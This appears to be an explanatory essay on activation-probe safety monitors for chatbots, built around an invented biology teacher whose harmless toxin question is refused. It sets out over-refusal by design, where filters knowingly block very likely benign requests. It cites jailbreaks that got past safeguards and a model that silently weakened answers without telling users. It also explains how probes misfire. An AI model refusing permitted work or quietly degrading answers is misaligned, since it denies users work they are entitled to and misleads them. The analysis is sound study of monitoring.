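# Should an AI monitor act on internal signals it cannot explain to the flagged user?

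## The problem: a refusal without a reason

Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, use automated monitors to catch dangerous requests. Some of these monitors use only the numbers that the model computes internally while it processes the user's words, not the words themselves. They reduce these numbers to a single score and block or divert the request when the score is too high. The technique requires little computation and is fairly accurate on the developers' own tests. But the score comes without a reason, so a user whose request is blocked may be unable to find out why or to show that the monitor was wrong.

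Suppose a school biology teacher preparing a lesson on nerve toxins asks a chatbot why botulinum toxin leaves muscles limp while tetanus toxin locks them in spasm, and how to explain this to sixteen-year-olds. Any decent textbook covers the topic. But a score in the company's system crosses a threshold, and the chatbot refuses to answer. Nobody at the company has read her question, and the refusal doesn't say what in her question triggered it.

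The teacher is invented, but her predicament is close to real ones. In June 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 and blocked almost all biology queries to it, for fear of helping someone build a weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a narrower filter in August. With that filter, the system handed about 85% fewer biology requests to a less capable model in the company's tests. Ordinary educational questions should now mostly get through, but toxicology remains restricted, and a lesson on nerve toxins falls into both categories. To keep what it calls a safety margin, Anthropic also blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, so the refusal she received may not have been a mistake.

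That post describes the biology filter as a set of "smaller, automated AI systems" and does not say whether they read the model's internal numbers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a filter that does read them, which screens an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. SC Media reports that Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards also start by reading the model's internal numbers.

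### From activations to a flag

A language model handles text in tokens, fragments about the size of a short word. For each token, it runs a long series of calculations through its layers. The intermediate results, called activations, are thousands of numbers that the model uses to produce the next token and then discards. Anthropic compares them to "gut intuitions" about a request. The comparison is useful but a little generous, since most of these numbers have no label that a person could read.

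A probe is a small classifier that turns the activations into a score. To build one, engineers run a large collection of harmful and harmless conversations through the model, record the activations, and adjust the probe until the harmful examples score high and the harmless ones low. The score for a new request then measures how closely its activations resemble those of the harmful examples. The company also picks a threshold, the score above which the system acts, and so decides how many harmless requests it will stop in order to miss fewer harmful ones. A score that crosses the threshold is called a flag, and no step in the process produces a written explanation for it.

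*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues at the AI company Reflection AI, 2026) plots the score for one harmful request token by token. The score climbs from near zero over 19 consecutive tokens, and the system flags the request at the first token above the threshold. A similar plot for the teacher's question would show where the score rose, perhaps at "toxin" or perhaps at a word with no obvious connection to danger. Even that could mislead, because the probe in the study keeps a running memory of the conversation, and the token that pushes the score over the threshold may not be the one that contributed most to the score.

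A text monitor is a second language model that reads what goes into and comes out of the first. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used one for comparison in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They added the user's text to a fixed set of instructions, passed the whole to another model, and took that model's written response as the verdict. Unlike a probe, this kind of monitor can write a rationale if the company asks for one, though the rationale may not be the real reason for the verdict.

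A flag also differs from the model's own decision to decline. Companies train their models to turn down dangerous requests, and a model that does so answers in prose. The teacher can reply that the material is for a class, and the model may then help. A probe can cut the model off halfway through a good answer, and the teacher cannot argue with it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists training the model to decline and using classifiers to block its responses as separate defences. Users will find the two hard to tell apart. By the company's account, people experience the safety margin as a model that refuses reasonable requests.

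### Why companies use probes

The main attraction of probes is that they add little to computing costs. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) argues that a probe only reuses activations the model has to compute anyway. Running a second model of similar ability over every conversation could double computing costs, as Kramár and colleagues point out. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small text classifier needs about 8 billion. Anthropic's first generation of text-reading classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs, while the newer system, in which a probe screens all traffic, adds roughly 1%.

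Probes are also fast enough to score each token as the model produces it, which lets the system stop an answer midway. When Alfano and colleagues gave their probe its own graphics processor, output fell by only 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users. The probe detected 93.1% of the harmful passages in their tests, compared with 72.7% for a text monitor, when both were set to flag at most 5% of a collection of harmless conversations. Google now uses probes on live versions of Gemini, and OpenAI runs what it calls activation classifiers on two of its GPT-5.6 models.

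The finding most relevant to the teacher is that Cunningham and colleagues' probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers they compared it with. In their full system, though, a high probe score sends the exchange to a second classifier rather than triggering a refusal by itself. The system then combines the two results into a number, which still doesn't explain a refusal.

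### What "cannot explain" can mean

Suppose the teacher asks the company why the system refused, and the company replies that it cannot tell her. It could be unable to explain for at least three reasons, and some would excuse it more than others.

Perhaps nobody knows what the score responds to. The engineers know how they trained the probe and how it performed on test data, but they may not be able to tell whether this score rose because the request touched on something dangerous, because it used the vocabulary of neurotoxicology, or because a request for a step-by-step account looks much the same whoever makes it. If current tools cannot distinguish between these explanations, the engineers will not find the answer by investigating more carefully.

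The company may also be able to find a reason but not have looked. The simplest way is for a person to read the message, and in the teacher's case a minute would be enough to see a lesson plan. That would show that the score was a poor guide, though not what moved it. There are also technical methods. *Looking Inside*, from Zenity Labs, the research arm of a security vendor, describes a probe on a small open model and asks whether its verdict could be explained to the blocked user. The lab's answer was a second classifier that works on "features", patterns in the activations that researchers have described in words. The lab tried it on a made-up prompt that used role-play to get instructions for a bomb. The active features included one for questions about making explosives and other hazardous substances, one for attempts to give the model an uncensored persona, and one for chat data in which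 assistants give incorrect or potentially harmful answers. The last would have told the user very little. Zenity Labs concedes that many features fire at once and that some have no clear meaning or no link to the topic, but the extra computation was negligible. When a partial reason takes so little computation to get, a company that says it cannot give one may simply not have tried.

The company may also know the reason and choose not to share it. Anthropic's biology filter learns from what the company calls a constitution, a set of rules that separate permitted from restricted content. The August announcement describes how staff and outside experts revised these rules but does not include them. There is a respectable reason to withhold them. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors already know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research, and an exact account of what triggers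 the filter would make this easier. But withholding the rules would also hide a careless rule or badly chosen training examples, and the teacher cannot tell whether that is happening in her case.

These distinctions have a precursor in a scheme by the scholar Jenna Burrell, which the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) summarizes as three kinds of opacity. Intentional opacity is deliberate concealment, which corresponds closely to the company that will not say. Intrinsic opacity arises from how the system works and corresponds closely to the score that nobody understands. The third kind, illiterate opacity, covers systems that only people with technical training can follow. A printout of feature numbers would be opaque to the teacher in this way, giving her an explanation she could not use. The scheme does not cover the company that has not looked, though this may well be the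 usual situation where no person reviews the flags.

In practice, a single refusal can go unexplained for all of these reasons at once. The company does not disclose its rules, has not read the teacher's message, and even after reading it could not say which activations raised the score enough to trigger the refusal.

### Notice, a reason and a remedy

What the teacher is owed depends partly on what she is asking for. The least she might want is notice that the system intervened. Users do not always get it. When Fable 5 came out, Fortune (2026) reported that the model would weaken its answers to certain requests about building advanced AI without telling the user. Anthropic changed course within days, and the system card, the safety document that Anthropic (2026) issued with the model, now describes a switch to another model instead. If the teacher had received an answer weakened without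 notice, she would have assumed it was the best the model could do, and perhaps taught it.

The teacher might also want a reason. Rob Patro, who maintains a widely used genomics program, asked Fable 5 to plan its rewrite in another programming language. The classifier rejected the request at once, and the system offered an older model instead. "Naturally, I wanted to know why the prompt was rejected," Patro (2026) wrote in *Fable is not a useful model*. Software developers who reach Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface do get a category with each refusal, but the word "biology" would tell the teacher nothing she did not know when she typed the question. Her question may not even be the cause, because the checks cover everything the model reads. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, an Anthropic help page, warns that files, search results or stored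 memories can trigger a block. If the textbook chapter she attached triggered this one, rewording her question would not help.

A remedy would change the outcome. On Fable 5, a less capable model would answer her by default, which is probably good enough for a school lesson. She could also edit her message and try again, or send feedback. Anthropic says that reports of wrongly blocked requests help it narrow the safeguards, which benefits later users, but it doesn't promise on the page to rule on her case.

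Getting one of these does not guarantee the others. A reviewer could approve the lesson plan without learning why the score rose, and the teacher could receive an accurate reason and still be refused. The teacher, who has a class at nine the next morning, would presumably settle for the remedy. Patro was offered another model and still wanted the reason.

Due process is the old legal principle that a person should have notice, a chance to answer and an impartial decision-maker, before or after losing something that matters to them. Contestability is whether the person can in fact challenge a decision and get it changed. An appeal form that nobody reads provides a procedure but no contestability. Giving no reason weakens both due process and contestability, because someone who does not know the charge can only guess at the defence. The teacher can prove that she teaches biology, but she doesn't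 know whether that is relevant.

Constitutional guarantees of due process bind governments. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment applies to the federal government and the Fourteenth to the states, but neither applies to a private company that declines to answer a question about tetanus. For such a company, due process is a standard of fairness unless a statute makes part of it a legal duty, as European Union law does for certain decisions. Fairness also requires more process when the loss is greater. Suspending an account on which someone's livelihood depends calls for more than delaying a lesson plan by ten minutes.

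Whether a company should act on a score it cannot explain to the teacher therefore depends on several narrower questions. How does a probe produce its score, and why does the score come without a reason? How likely is a flagged person to mean harm, and what does the system do to them? What do they learn about the decision, and can they get it changed? What do the laws on content moderation and automated decisions require, and how have courts ruled on unexplained scores? Can anyone accurately explain a score afterwards? Could the scores harm some groups more than others, and could an outsider find out if they did? If the answers weigh against acting, is the danger of a biological weapon or a large cyberattack grave enough to justify it anyway?

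## How the score is computed, and why it contains no reason

Engineers make nearly every choice that determines the teacher's score before she types her question. The monitor then computes the score with a few lines of arithmetic on the activations.

### From labelled examples to weights

Each training example carries a label, 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless, and developers get these labels in different ways. For Google's cybersecurity probe, Kramár and colleagues used short attack prompts that security experts had collected and labelled, along with harmless questions that look like attacks. Cunningham and colleagues took their labels from a larger classifier, so their probe in effect imitates that classifier's verdicts. Alfano and colleagues had a language model split each conversation into chunks, roughly one per request, action or explanation, and work through a chart of policy questions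 about each chunk. A chunk received a label only if every route still open on the chart led to the same verdict. This produced 233,735 harmful and 807,337 harmless chunks for training.

The chart supplies something like reasons, since each label is based on answers to specific questions about the policy. But the probe is trained only on the resulting 1 or 0, not on those answers, so any reason a refusal might have had is lost at this step.

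The probe itself starts as a formula with blanks. For a linear probe, the simple kind that Cunningham and colleagues use, the formula is

score = σ(w·x + b)

Here x is the list of activations for one token, and w is a list of weights, one for each activation. The expression w·x is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The bias, b, shifts this sum up or down. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts the total to a number between 0 and 1, and a total of zero gives 0.5.

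Training sets w and b. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) used about the most transparent method there is. He condensed each request into one list of activations, averaged the lists for 100 harmful requests and for 100 harmless ones, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The difference, scaled to a standard length, gave the weights. An activation that is higher on average in the harmful examples gets a positive weight, one that is lower gets a negative weight, and one that is about the same in both gets a weight near zero. No one has to know what an activation stands for to compute its weight.

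Company probes reach their weights by trial and correction. The engineers begin with random weights, score every example and measure how wrong the scores are. The usual measure for an example with label y and score p is

loss = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

A harmful example that scores 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the total, and one that scores 0.1 adds about 2.3. A program then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the total, and repeats the process. Kramár and colleagues ran it through their training set a thousand times.

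Each label covers a whole exchange, which makes training difficult because most of the words in a harmful exchange are harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each token's loss in proportion to e^z, where z is the token's score before the sigmoid, so that training concentrates on the highest-scoring tokens. In a harmful exchange these are probably the harmful part, and in a harmless one they are the tokens most likely to cause a false alarm.

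The weights record only which activations happened to separate one set of examples from the other, not a rule. Any difference between the sets may have contributed, including tone, length or the habits of whoever wrote them. With a rule such as "no instructions for making a listed toxin", a person can dispute whether the toxin is on the list or whether the answer amounts to instructions.

Other weights would also have worked. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their designs from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on a separate set of examples. They found that performance could vary substantially between starting points, so a borderline question might well pass one version and fail another. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) notes that when engineers force a probe to rely on only a few activations, and many activations rise and fall together,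 the choice among them is partly arbitrary. It also notes that probes can score well even on control tasks with random labels. A list of the largest weights would therefore be an unreliable explanation of why anyone was refused, even if each activation had a name.

The last step is setting the threshold, which involves a judgement about whose inconvenience matters. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error. A missed attack counted 5, a flag on ordinary harmless traffic counted 50, and a flag on a harmless question that resembles an attack counted only 2. These look-alikes included requests to explain a famous data breach and questions from learners on security training sites. The weighting is defensible because attacks are rare and ordinary users are many, but a flag on the teacher who asked about nerve toxins would count only 2.

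### Combining the tokens

The formula gives a number for each token, and the system needs one decision about the request. The simplest rule is to average w·x over all n tokens,

(w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

and then add b and apply the sigmoid. Cunningham and colleagues instead average over a sliding window, the latest 16 tokens, during training. Without some averaging, they explain, one token with a freakishly high activation could flag a whole exchange. In live use they switch to a moving average, which takes less memory. Its new value is α times the latest token's result plus (1 − α) times the old value, and Kramár and colleagues set α at 0.5 when they tried it.

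Another option is the maximum, which keeps the highest-scoring token and ignores the rest. Attention weighting is more elaborate. It uses two lists of weights, q to determine how much each token counts and v to determine what it contributes:

Σ e^(q·xⱼ) (v·xⱼ) / Σ e^(q·xⱼ)

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests combines several of these ideas. It passes the activations through a small neural network, computes attention-weighted averages in windows of ten tokens, and takes the highest average.

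All this fits on a page if the numbers are small enough. Suppose the teacher's question had only three tokens, "tetanus", "toxin" and "pupils", and the model computed only three activations for each. Let the weights be w = (2, −1, 0.5), the bias b = −3 and the threshold 0.5. The activations, which are invented, give these results:

| Token | Activations | w·x |
|---|---|---|
| "tetanus" | (2, 0.5, 1) | 4 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 4 |
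| "toxin" | (1.5, 0, 1) | 3 − 0 + 0.5 = 3.5 |
| "pupils" | (0.2, 1.4, 0) | 0.4 − 1.4 + 0 = −1 |

The mean of 4, 3.5 and −1 is about 2.17. Adding the bias gives −0.83, and the sigmoid turns that into a score of about 0.30. The teacher gets her answer. Under the maximum, the system keeps only the 4, adds the bias to get 1, and arrives at about 0.73. The teacher gets a refusal. Other rules fall in between:

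| Rule | Combined w·x | Score | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | 2.17 | 0.30 | no |
| Highest moving average (α = 0.5, starting from 0) | 2.75 | 0.44 | no |
| Highest average of two neighbouring tokens | 3.75 | 0.68 | yes |
| Attention weighting, with w serving as both q and v | 3.79 | 0.69 | yes |
| Maximum | 4 | 0.73 | yes |

The words, activations and weights are the same in every row. Real systems can be just as sensitive to the choice of rule. One of Kramár and colleagues' attention probes flagged none of their very long, harmless coding prompts. A probe trained the same way, but using a maximum instead of the attention weighting to score new text, flagged 44%. Engineers choose among these rules for sound reasons that have nothing to do with toxins or teachers, such as how well the probe handles prompts of a million tokens.

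Even if the company disclosed the nine activations, the weights, the bias, the rule and the threshold, the teacher would have nothing to answer. She could check that 4 − 0.5 + 0.5 is 4. She could see that "tetanus" set the score, that the first activation contributed most of it, and that she would not have been flagged at a combined value of 3 or less. To object, she would have to argue that the first activation should have been 1 instead of 2, or that its weight was too high. But the activation is what the model computed, and the weight is what fitted the examples. She might guess that the second activation, which is high for "pupils" and lowers the score, has to do with education, but it could equally well respond to plural nouns or to the last word of a sentence.

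In a full-size model, even checking the score becomes impractical. Google's Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, each with 5,376 activations per token, so a linear probe on every layer would need 333,312 weights. A forty-token question would produce about 13 million activations. Alfano and colleagues' probe has 349,697 adjustable numbers, and its score doesn't divide neatly into one contribution per word because the probe has a running memory. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) calls activations in this raw form "opaque to a human reader" and proposes translating them into text.

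### Why 0.73 is not a 73% chance

The sigmoid guarantees only that the score is between 0 and 1. The teacher's 0.73 would be a probability only if the probe were calibrated, so that about 73% of all requests scoring about 0.73 were harmful. She could understandably misread the score as meaning that the company is 73% sure she is dangerous.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They trained probes on Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B to detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which a bad answer could do serious harm. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the training examples. It also labelled the test texts, which came from six other collections, including medical notes and mental-health posts. The probes' average AUROC was above 0.91, which means that a randomly chosen high-stakes text scored higher than a randomly chosen low-stakes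 one more than 91% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Their calibration was less consistent. On most of the collections, the scores underestimated how often texts were high-stakes. Calibration was especially poor for the mental-health posts and for a set of doctor–patient dialogues, though there were only 86 dialogues. To choose uncertain cases to send to a second model, the team took the texts with scores nearest the median, because a score of 0.5 did not reliably mark the greatest uncertainty.

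So the same score can mean different things for different kinds of text, and no single conversion table would fix that. The test collections were half high-stakes by design, whereas harmful requests are rare in ordinary traffic. Developers don't need calibration to run a monitor, because they can set a threshold using only the order of the scores. Kramár and colleagues set theirs by weighted error, and Alfano and colleagues by the share of harmless conversations it would flag. A company that told the teacher her 0.73 was a level of suspicion would be giving the score a meaning it wasn't designed to have.

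### What probes respond to

Even if the weights hold no rule, experiments may show what tends to raise the score, which is sometimes a single word. McKenzie and colleagues wrote a message from someone who had collected a food delivery through the emergency exit doors and wondered whether this was very wrong. The probe classified the message as high-stakes, but switched to low-stakes when they removed the word "emergency". The team had already tried to prevent this kind of error. The first training examples GPT-4o generated relied too heavily on particular words, so the team generated new ones in stages and discarded those that a simple word-counting program could classify too easily.

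Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *False Sense of Security* that such errors are typical. They trained probes on several open models to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on test prompts from the same collections as the training prompts, but a crude classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well, mostly above 95%. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt and keep the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the rewritten prompts. When GPT-4o reworded two sets of these harmless prompts so that they no longer sounded like the originals, the probes let through at least 83%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of another set of safe prompts that contained alarming words, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python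 process.

A probe that flags prompts about baking has clearly learned the phrasing of its training examples. But each of these probes was trained on one harmful collection and one harmless one, and if the two differ in style, a probe can separate them by style alone. The word counter's strong results may mean only that the test was too easy to reveal anything more. McKenzie and colleagues ran a similar comparison on texts unlike their training data, and their probe did significantly better than the word counter. Schwarz used the same collection of alarming but safe prompts as Wang and colleagues, and his probes flagged few of them. The two studies took activations from different layers and combined the tokens differently, so it is hard to say which choice explains the different results.

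Even a probe that doesn't just react to single words can still react to the topic. Schwarz built 450 pairs of requests. The two requests in each pair had the same subject and a similar form, but one asked for harmful help and the other for legitimate work such as analysis or authorised defence. On the main set of 70 pairs, the probes for five open models caught 94 to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69 to 99% of the harmless ones. For the Llama model, 69 of the 70 harmless requests crossed the threshold.

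Within a pair, the probes scored the harmful request higher 83 to 93% of the time. But a harmless question about one subject often scored higher than a harmful question about another, so no single threshold could separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Even when Schwarz picked new thresholds using the pairs, the average of the two error rates stayed between 23 and 33%. If questions about nerve toxins tend to score high, the teacher's question could score lower than the harmful question it is paired with and still exceed the threshold.

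Schwarz trained on only 200 requests, and a company would use far more, including harmless examples on dangerous subjects. His own results suggest this helps, because when he trained on labelled pairs, the probes recovered the distinction in all three models he tried. But it doesn't seem to remove the problem. The probe Kramár and colleagues selected had such examples in its training data, and it still flagged 0.7% of ordinary harmless prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions that resemble attacks. Alfano and colleagues got similar results with a million labelled chunks. At one setting, their probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some of them very long, and 5.73% of 750 harmless security requests.

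Some of this comes from the difficulty of the task and would affect any monitor. Evidently, a monitor that reads the text can also mistake a subject for a crime. Gemini 2.5 Flash, working from the text, flagged 14% of Kramár and colleagues' look-alike questions, twice as many as the probe. The text monitors that Alfano and colleagues tested also flagged security requests more often than coding sessions, though less often than the probe did.

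The same pattern appears when a probe targets the model's own conduct. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Fomin, David and LeVi tested whether probes can predict what a model is about to do. On Llama 3.1 8B, their probes identified the prompt's subject area almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999). For the model's future behaviour, the best AUROC was 0.801, and accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome. When they trained a probe on one subject area and tested it on another, the advantage vanished in five of six pairings. Another probe, on a Qwen model, perfectly separated two versions of the model but stayed below its threshold in all 342 cases where the model continued with something unsafe.

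A probe can pass its developers' tests for the wrong reason, and its score would not reveal this. Research on lie detection provides two examples, though neither involves monitors for dangerous requests. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested published probes that are supposed to respond to whether a model is telling the truth. Most had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94 on one set of tests, but almost all did worse than chance on another set designed to separate truthfulness from compliance. This suggests that they had been tracking obedience, which had merely coincided with truth. *Position* (2026), a paper on weak evidence in research on AI deception, reports that deception probes often flagged honest text that was sarcastic or that recited somebody else's words.

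Training labels can make a probe respond more to the general situation. Alfano and colleagues trained matched probes, some with a label for each chunk of a conversation and some with one label for the whole conversation. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes with chunk labels scored about 0.9 at picking out harmful requests, while those with conversation labels scored between 0.60 and 0.65. But the probes with conversation labels were slightly better at judging whether a conversation contained any harm. A developer who looked only at that second measure would choose the probe that is worse at finding the harmful part.

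Even the probe with chunk labels flagged 21% of the chunks labelled harmless in conversations that contained harm elsewhere, compared with 0.8% in entirely harmless conversations. Harm elsewhere in a conversation may raise a harmless chunk's score, but some of the labels may also have been wrong, since many of the flagged chunks appeared harmful when the researchers read them. At the same setting, the probe flagged 2.5% of the team's harmless synthetic conversations, 6.9% of those from deployment and 9.6% of those from one outside supplier.

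Better examples and finer labels can therefore bring a probe closer to the distinction its developers want, but they cannot supply facts that the text leaves out. Schwarz says the right verdict on a request depends on the text, the intent behind it and the context, including who is asking and with what authority. The activations depend only on the text. If the teacher mentions her class, the score may shift, but nobody could guarantee her the direction. If a poisoner typed her question word for word into an identical conversation, the probe would give both of them the same score.

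## What a flag proves and what the system does next

The teacher's flag shows that her question produced activations resembling those of the harmful training examples. How likely she is to mean harm also depends on how rare harmful requests are, which the score doesn't take into account. They are probably so rare that most people flagged by even an accurate monitor are harmless.

### Why most flags are false alarms

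Suppose a chatbot handles 1,000,000 exchanges, 20 of them harmful, and its monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.05%. The monitor catches 18 of the 20 harmful exchanges. It also flags 0.05% of the 999,980 harmless ones, which is about 500. The precision, the share of flagged exchanges that really are harmful, is then

18 / (18 + 500) ≈ 3.5%

Anyone who knows only that the system flagged a request should put the odds at about 28 to 1 that it was harmless.

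This is still a good monitor, because a flag greatly raises the odds that an exchange was harmful. Before the flag, those odds were about 1 to 50,000. A flag multiplies them by the recall divided by the false positive rate, 0.9 / 0.0005, or 1,800, which brings them to about 1 to 28. Harm remains unlikely because the starting odds were so low.

The 0.05% comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who tried their system on a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, a trial in which a system scores live requests without acting on them. It flagged 0.05% of the queries. Since that figure counts every flag, right or wrong, the false positive rate may be lower but can hardly be higher. The 20 harmful exchanges are simply an assumption, and the precision depends heavily on it:

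| Harmful exchanges per million | Precision of a flag | Precision after a second check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4% | 6% |
| 20 | 3.5% | 41% |
| 200 | 26% | 87% |

The last column assumes a second check that clears 95% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the true ones. In the main example, about 25 harmless and 17 harmful exchanges remain flagged, so the precision rises to about 41%. The second check also wrongly clears roughly one of the 18 attacks the system had caught.

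A second check helps this much only if it doesn't repeat the probe's mistakes. If the word "toxin" triggers both monitors, the second will confirm the error. Cunningham and colleagues compared how different monitors ranked a set of attempted attacks, and found that a probe and a text classifier agreed less than two text classifiers did. This suggests that a probe and a text classifier make a good pair. But the comparison used attacks, so it provides little evidence about whether the two would agree on a harmless question about tetanus.

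The odds also look different to someone who uses a chatbot every day. A person who sends 2,000 harmless requests a year, each with a 0.05% chance of a false flag, has a

1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

chance of at least one. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, as if each request were a separate draw from a lottery. Real errors cluster by subject. Somebody who mostly wants recipes and cover letters may never meet the monitor, while a student of network security, at the 6.7% rate that Kramár and colleagues found for harmless questions resembling attacks, has an even chance of a false flag after only ten of them.

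### When blocking is still worth it

Low precision doesn't by itself make blocking wrong. If p is the precision, H the harm that blocking a harmful request prevents, and C the cost of blocking a harmless one, then blocking does more good than damage when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

At a precision of 3.5%, blocking is justified only if the harm a correct block prevents is at least 28 times the harm a wrong block does. At 41%, about one and a half times is enough.

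H is the cost of a disaster multiplied by the chance that this answer would cause it. Suppose a biological attack would cost $10 billion and one in a million answered harmful requests leads to one. H is then $10,000. If a wrong refusal costs the teacher ten minutes, worth perhaps $10, the expected harm from answering is $350 and the expected cost of wrongly refusing is just under $10, so the company should block. Now suppose the company responds to the same flag by banning a freelance programmer, who loses $20,000 of work. The expected cost of a wrongful ban is $19,300, far above the $350 of expected harm. Even after a second check, the expected harm is $4,100 and the expected cost of a wrongful ban is $11,800. Evidence that easily justifies a refusal can therefore fall well short of justifying a ban.

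A ban may also prevent later attempts, which would raise H. But if a refusal has already stopped the dangerous answer, only the further harm that a ban prevents should count in favour of the ban.

Strictly, p should be the chance that a particular request is harmful, but precision is an average over all flags. A request that barely crosses the threshold is less likely to be harmful than one that scores near the top. A company that applies the average to everyone will therefore block some borderline requests that the rule would let through. To estimate p for each request, it would need scores that work as probabilities, and probes' scores are often poorly calibrated.

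Developers make this trade-off even when they never write down a figure for harm. Kramár and colleagues give a weight of 5 to the rate of missed attacks and 50 to the rate of flags on ordinary traffic. At 20 harmful exchanges in a million, there are 50,000 harmless exchanges for every harmful one, so one missed attack counts as much as 5,000 wrongly flagged ordinary requests, even though the weight on flags is ten times larger.

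An earlier version of their method gave missed attacks a weight of 1. With that weight, the design they later selected flagged only 2.0% of the harmless look-alike questions, but it missed 16.7% of short attack prompts, compared with 8.6% under the final weights. It also missed 70% of attacks that a language model had disguised as stories, compared with 42%. The team found these miss rates too high and raised the weight to 5. No measurement could have shown that 5 was right, because the choice depends on how many learners they were willing to turn away for each extra attack they stopped.

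A block also prevents less harm if attackers can get around it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found universal jailbreaks in every round of its cybersecurity testing, often within hours. A universal jailbreak is a way of phrasing requests that defeats the safeguards on many prohibited tasks. OpenAI worked to fix the ones the institute reported, but the institute expects to find more. If skilled attackers evade the system, a disproportionate share of the people it catches will be unskilled attackers or innocent users.

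OpenAI reasonably replies that serious misuse takes many steps. By its account, a cyberattack that gains much from the model needs dozens to hundreds of exchanges, and someone trying to make a bioweapon would probably need repeated help with troubleshooting. The full monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 80.6% of OpenAI's cybersecurity test cases. If each attempt had an independent 19.4% chance of getting through, the chance of ten in a row getting through would be less than one in ten million. But attempts that use a working jailbreak aren't independent, because whatever got the first request through will probably work on the next.

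### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

When the possible harm is enormous, the cost rule can favour blocking requests that are almost certainly innocent. Anthropic did this openly with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic sorts biology requests into clearly benign, very likely benign, dual-use (the same knowledge serves medicine and weapons) and clearly harmful. The filter blocks everything except the clearly benign. The very likely benign requests it blocks are the safety margin, which covered almost all of biology at the June launch.

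Anthropic did this because refining the filter first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. The fallback to another Claude model also made a wrong block less harmful, since most people got a lower-quality answer instead of none. Because C was small, the company could accept very low precision.

In August the company narrowed the margin. Staff rewrote the filter's rules to spell out harmless uses, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, generated new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. If the new filter still catches what it should, the 85% drop in fallbacks means no more than about 15% of the earlier ones involved anything the company now considers worth blocking. The drop does not show how many of the remaining fallbacks are mistakes, and Anthropic says only that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and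 dual-use content. Requests about virology, molecular design and toxicology still go to the less capable model, even when the work is legitimate.

Anthropic calls a block inside the margin a false positive, even though the system is designed to block questions there. If the teacher's question falls there, proving that she is harmless would not show that the system had malfunctioned.

A change to the cybersecurity filter is harder to defend under the cost rule. In June, researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. The US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic took the model offline for everyone. Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but acknowledged that it also flags harmless coding and debugging more often. Yet Anthropic had found in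 its own tests that every other model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. On that evidence, blocking the technique prevented very little harm and interrupted programmers more often. The block is easier to justify if the alternative was losing the model altogether, though the flagged programmers have no part in the dispute between Anthropic and the government.

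Neither of Anthropic's posts says whether these classifiers read activations, but the arithmetic is the same either way.

### Whether the probe decides alone

Narrowing the margin can spare harmless users, and so can a cascade, in which a monitor that uses little compute screens everything and a slower one examines what it flags. Three published designs differ considerably in how much the probe affects the outcome.

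In the design OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.6 in July 2026, a high score from the probe cannot block an answer by itself. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check examines it. The answer resumes if the check finds nothing harmful, so a false alarm from the probe usually just delays the answer briefly. Probes also help select conversations for a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. This model assigns the response to a category in a list of threats and blocks it if the category is high-risk.

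The safety reasoner writes out its reasoning, and OpenAI let outside testers read it. So some blocks have a written rationale, even though the probe's score came without one. That rationale may not be the true reason for the block, but it would give a blocked user something specific to dispute.

Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade with two thresholds. The system uses the probe's score alone to allow requests below the lower threshold and to treat those above the upper one as attacks. If the score falls in between, a language model, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the text and decides. In the version they highlight, Flash handled about 8% of requests and the probe decided the other 92%. The combination made fewer weighted errors than either monitor alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. Sending more requests to Flash eventually made the results worse, presumably because Flash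 began to overrule the probe where the probe was right.

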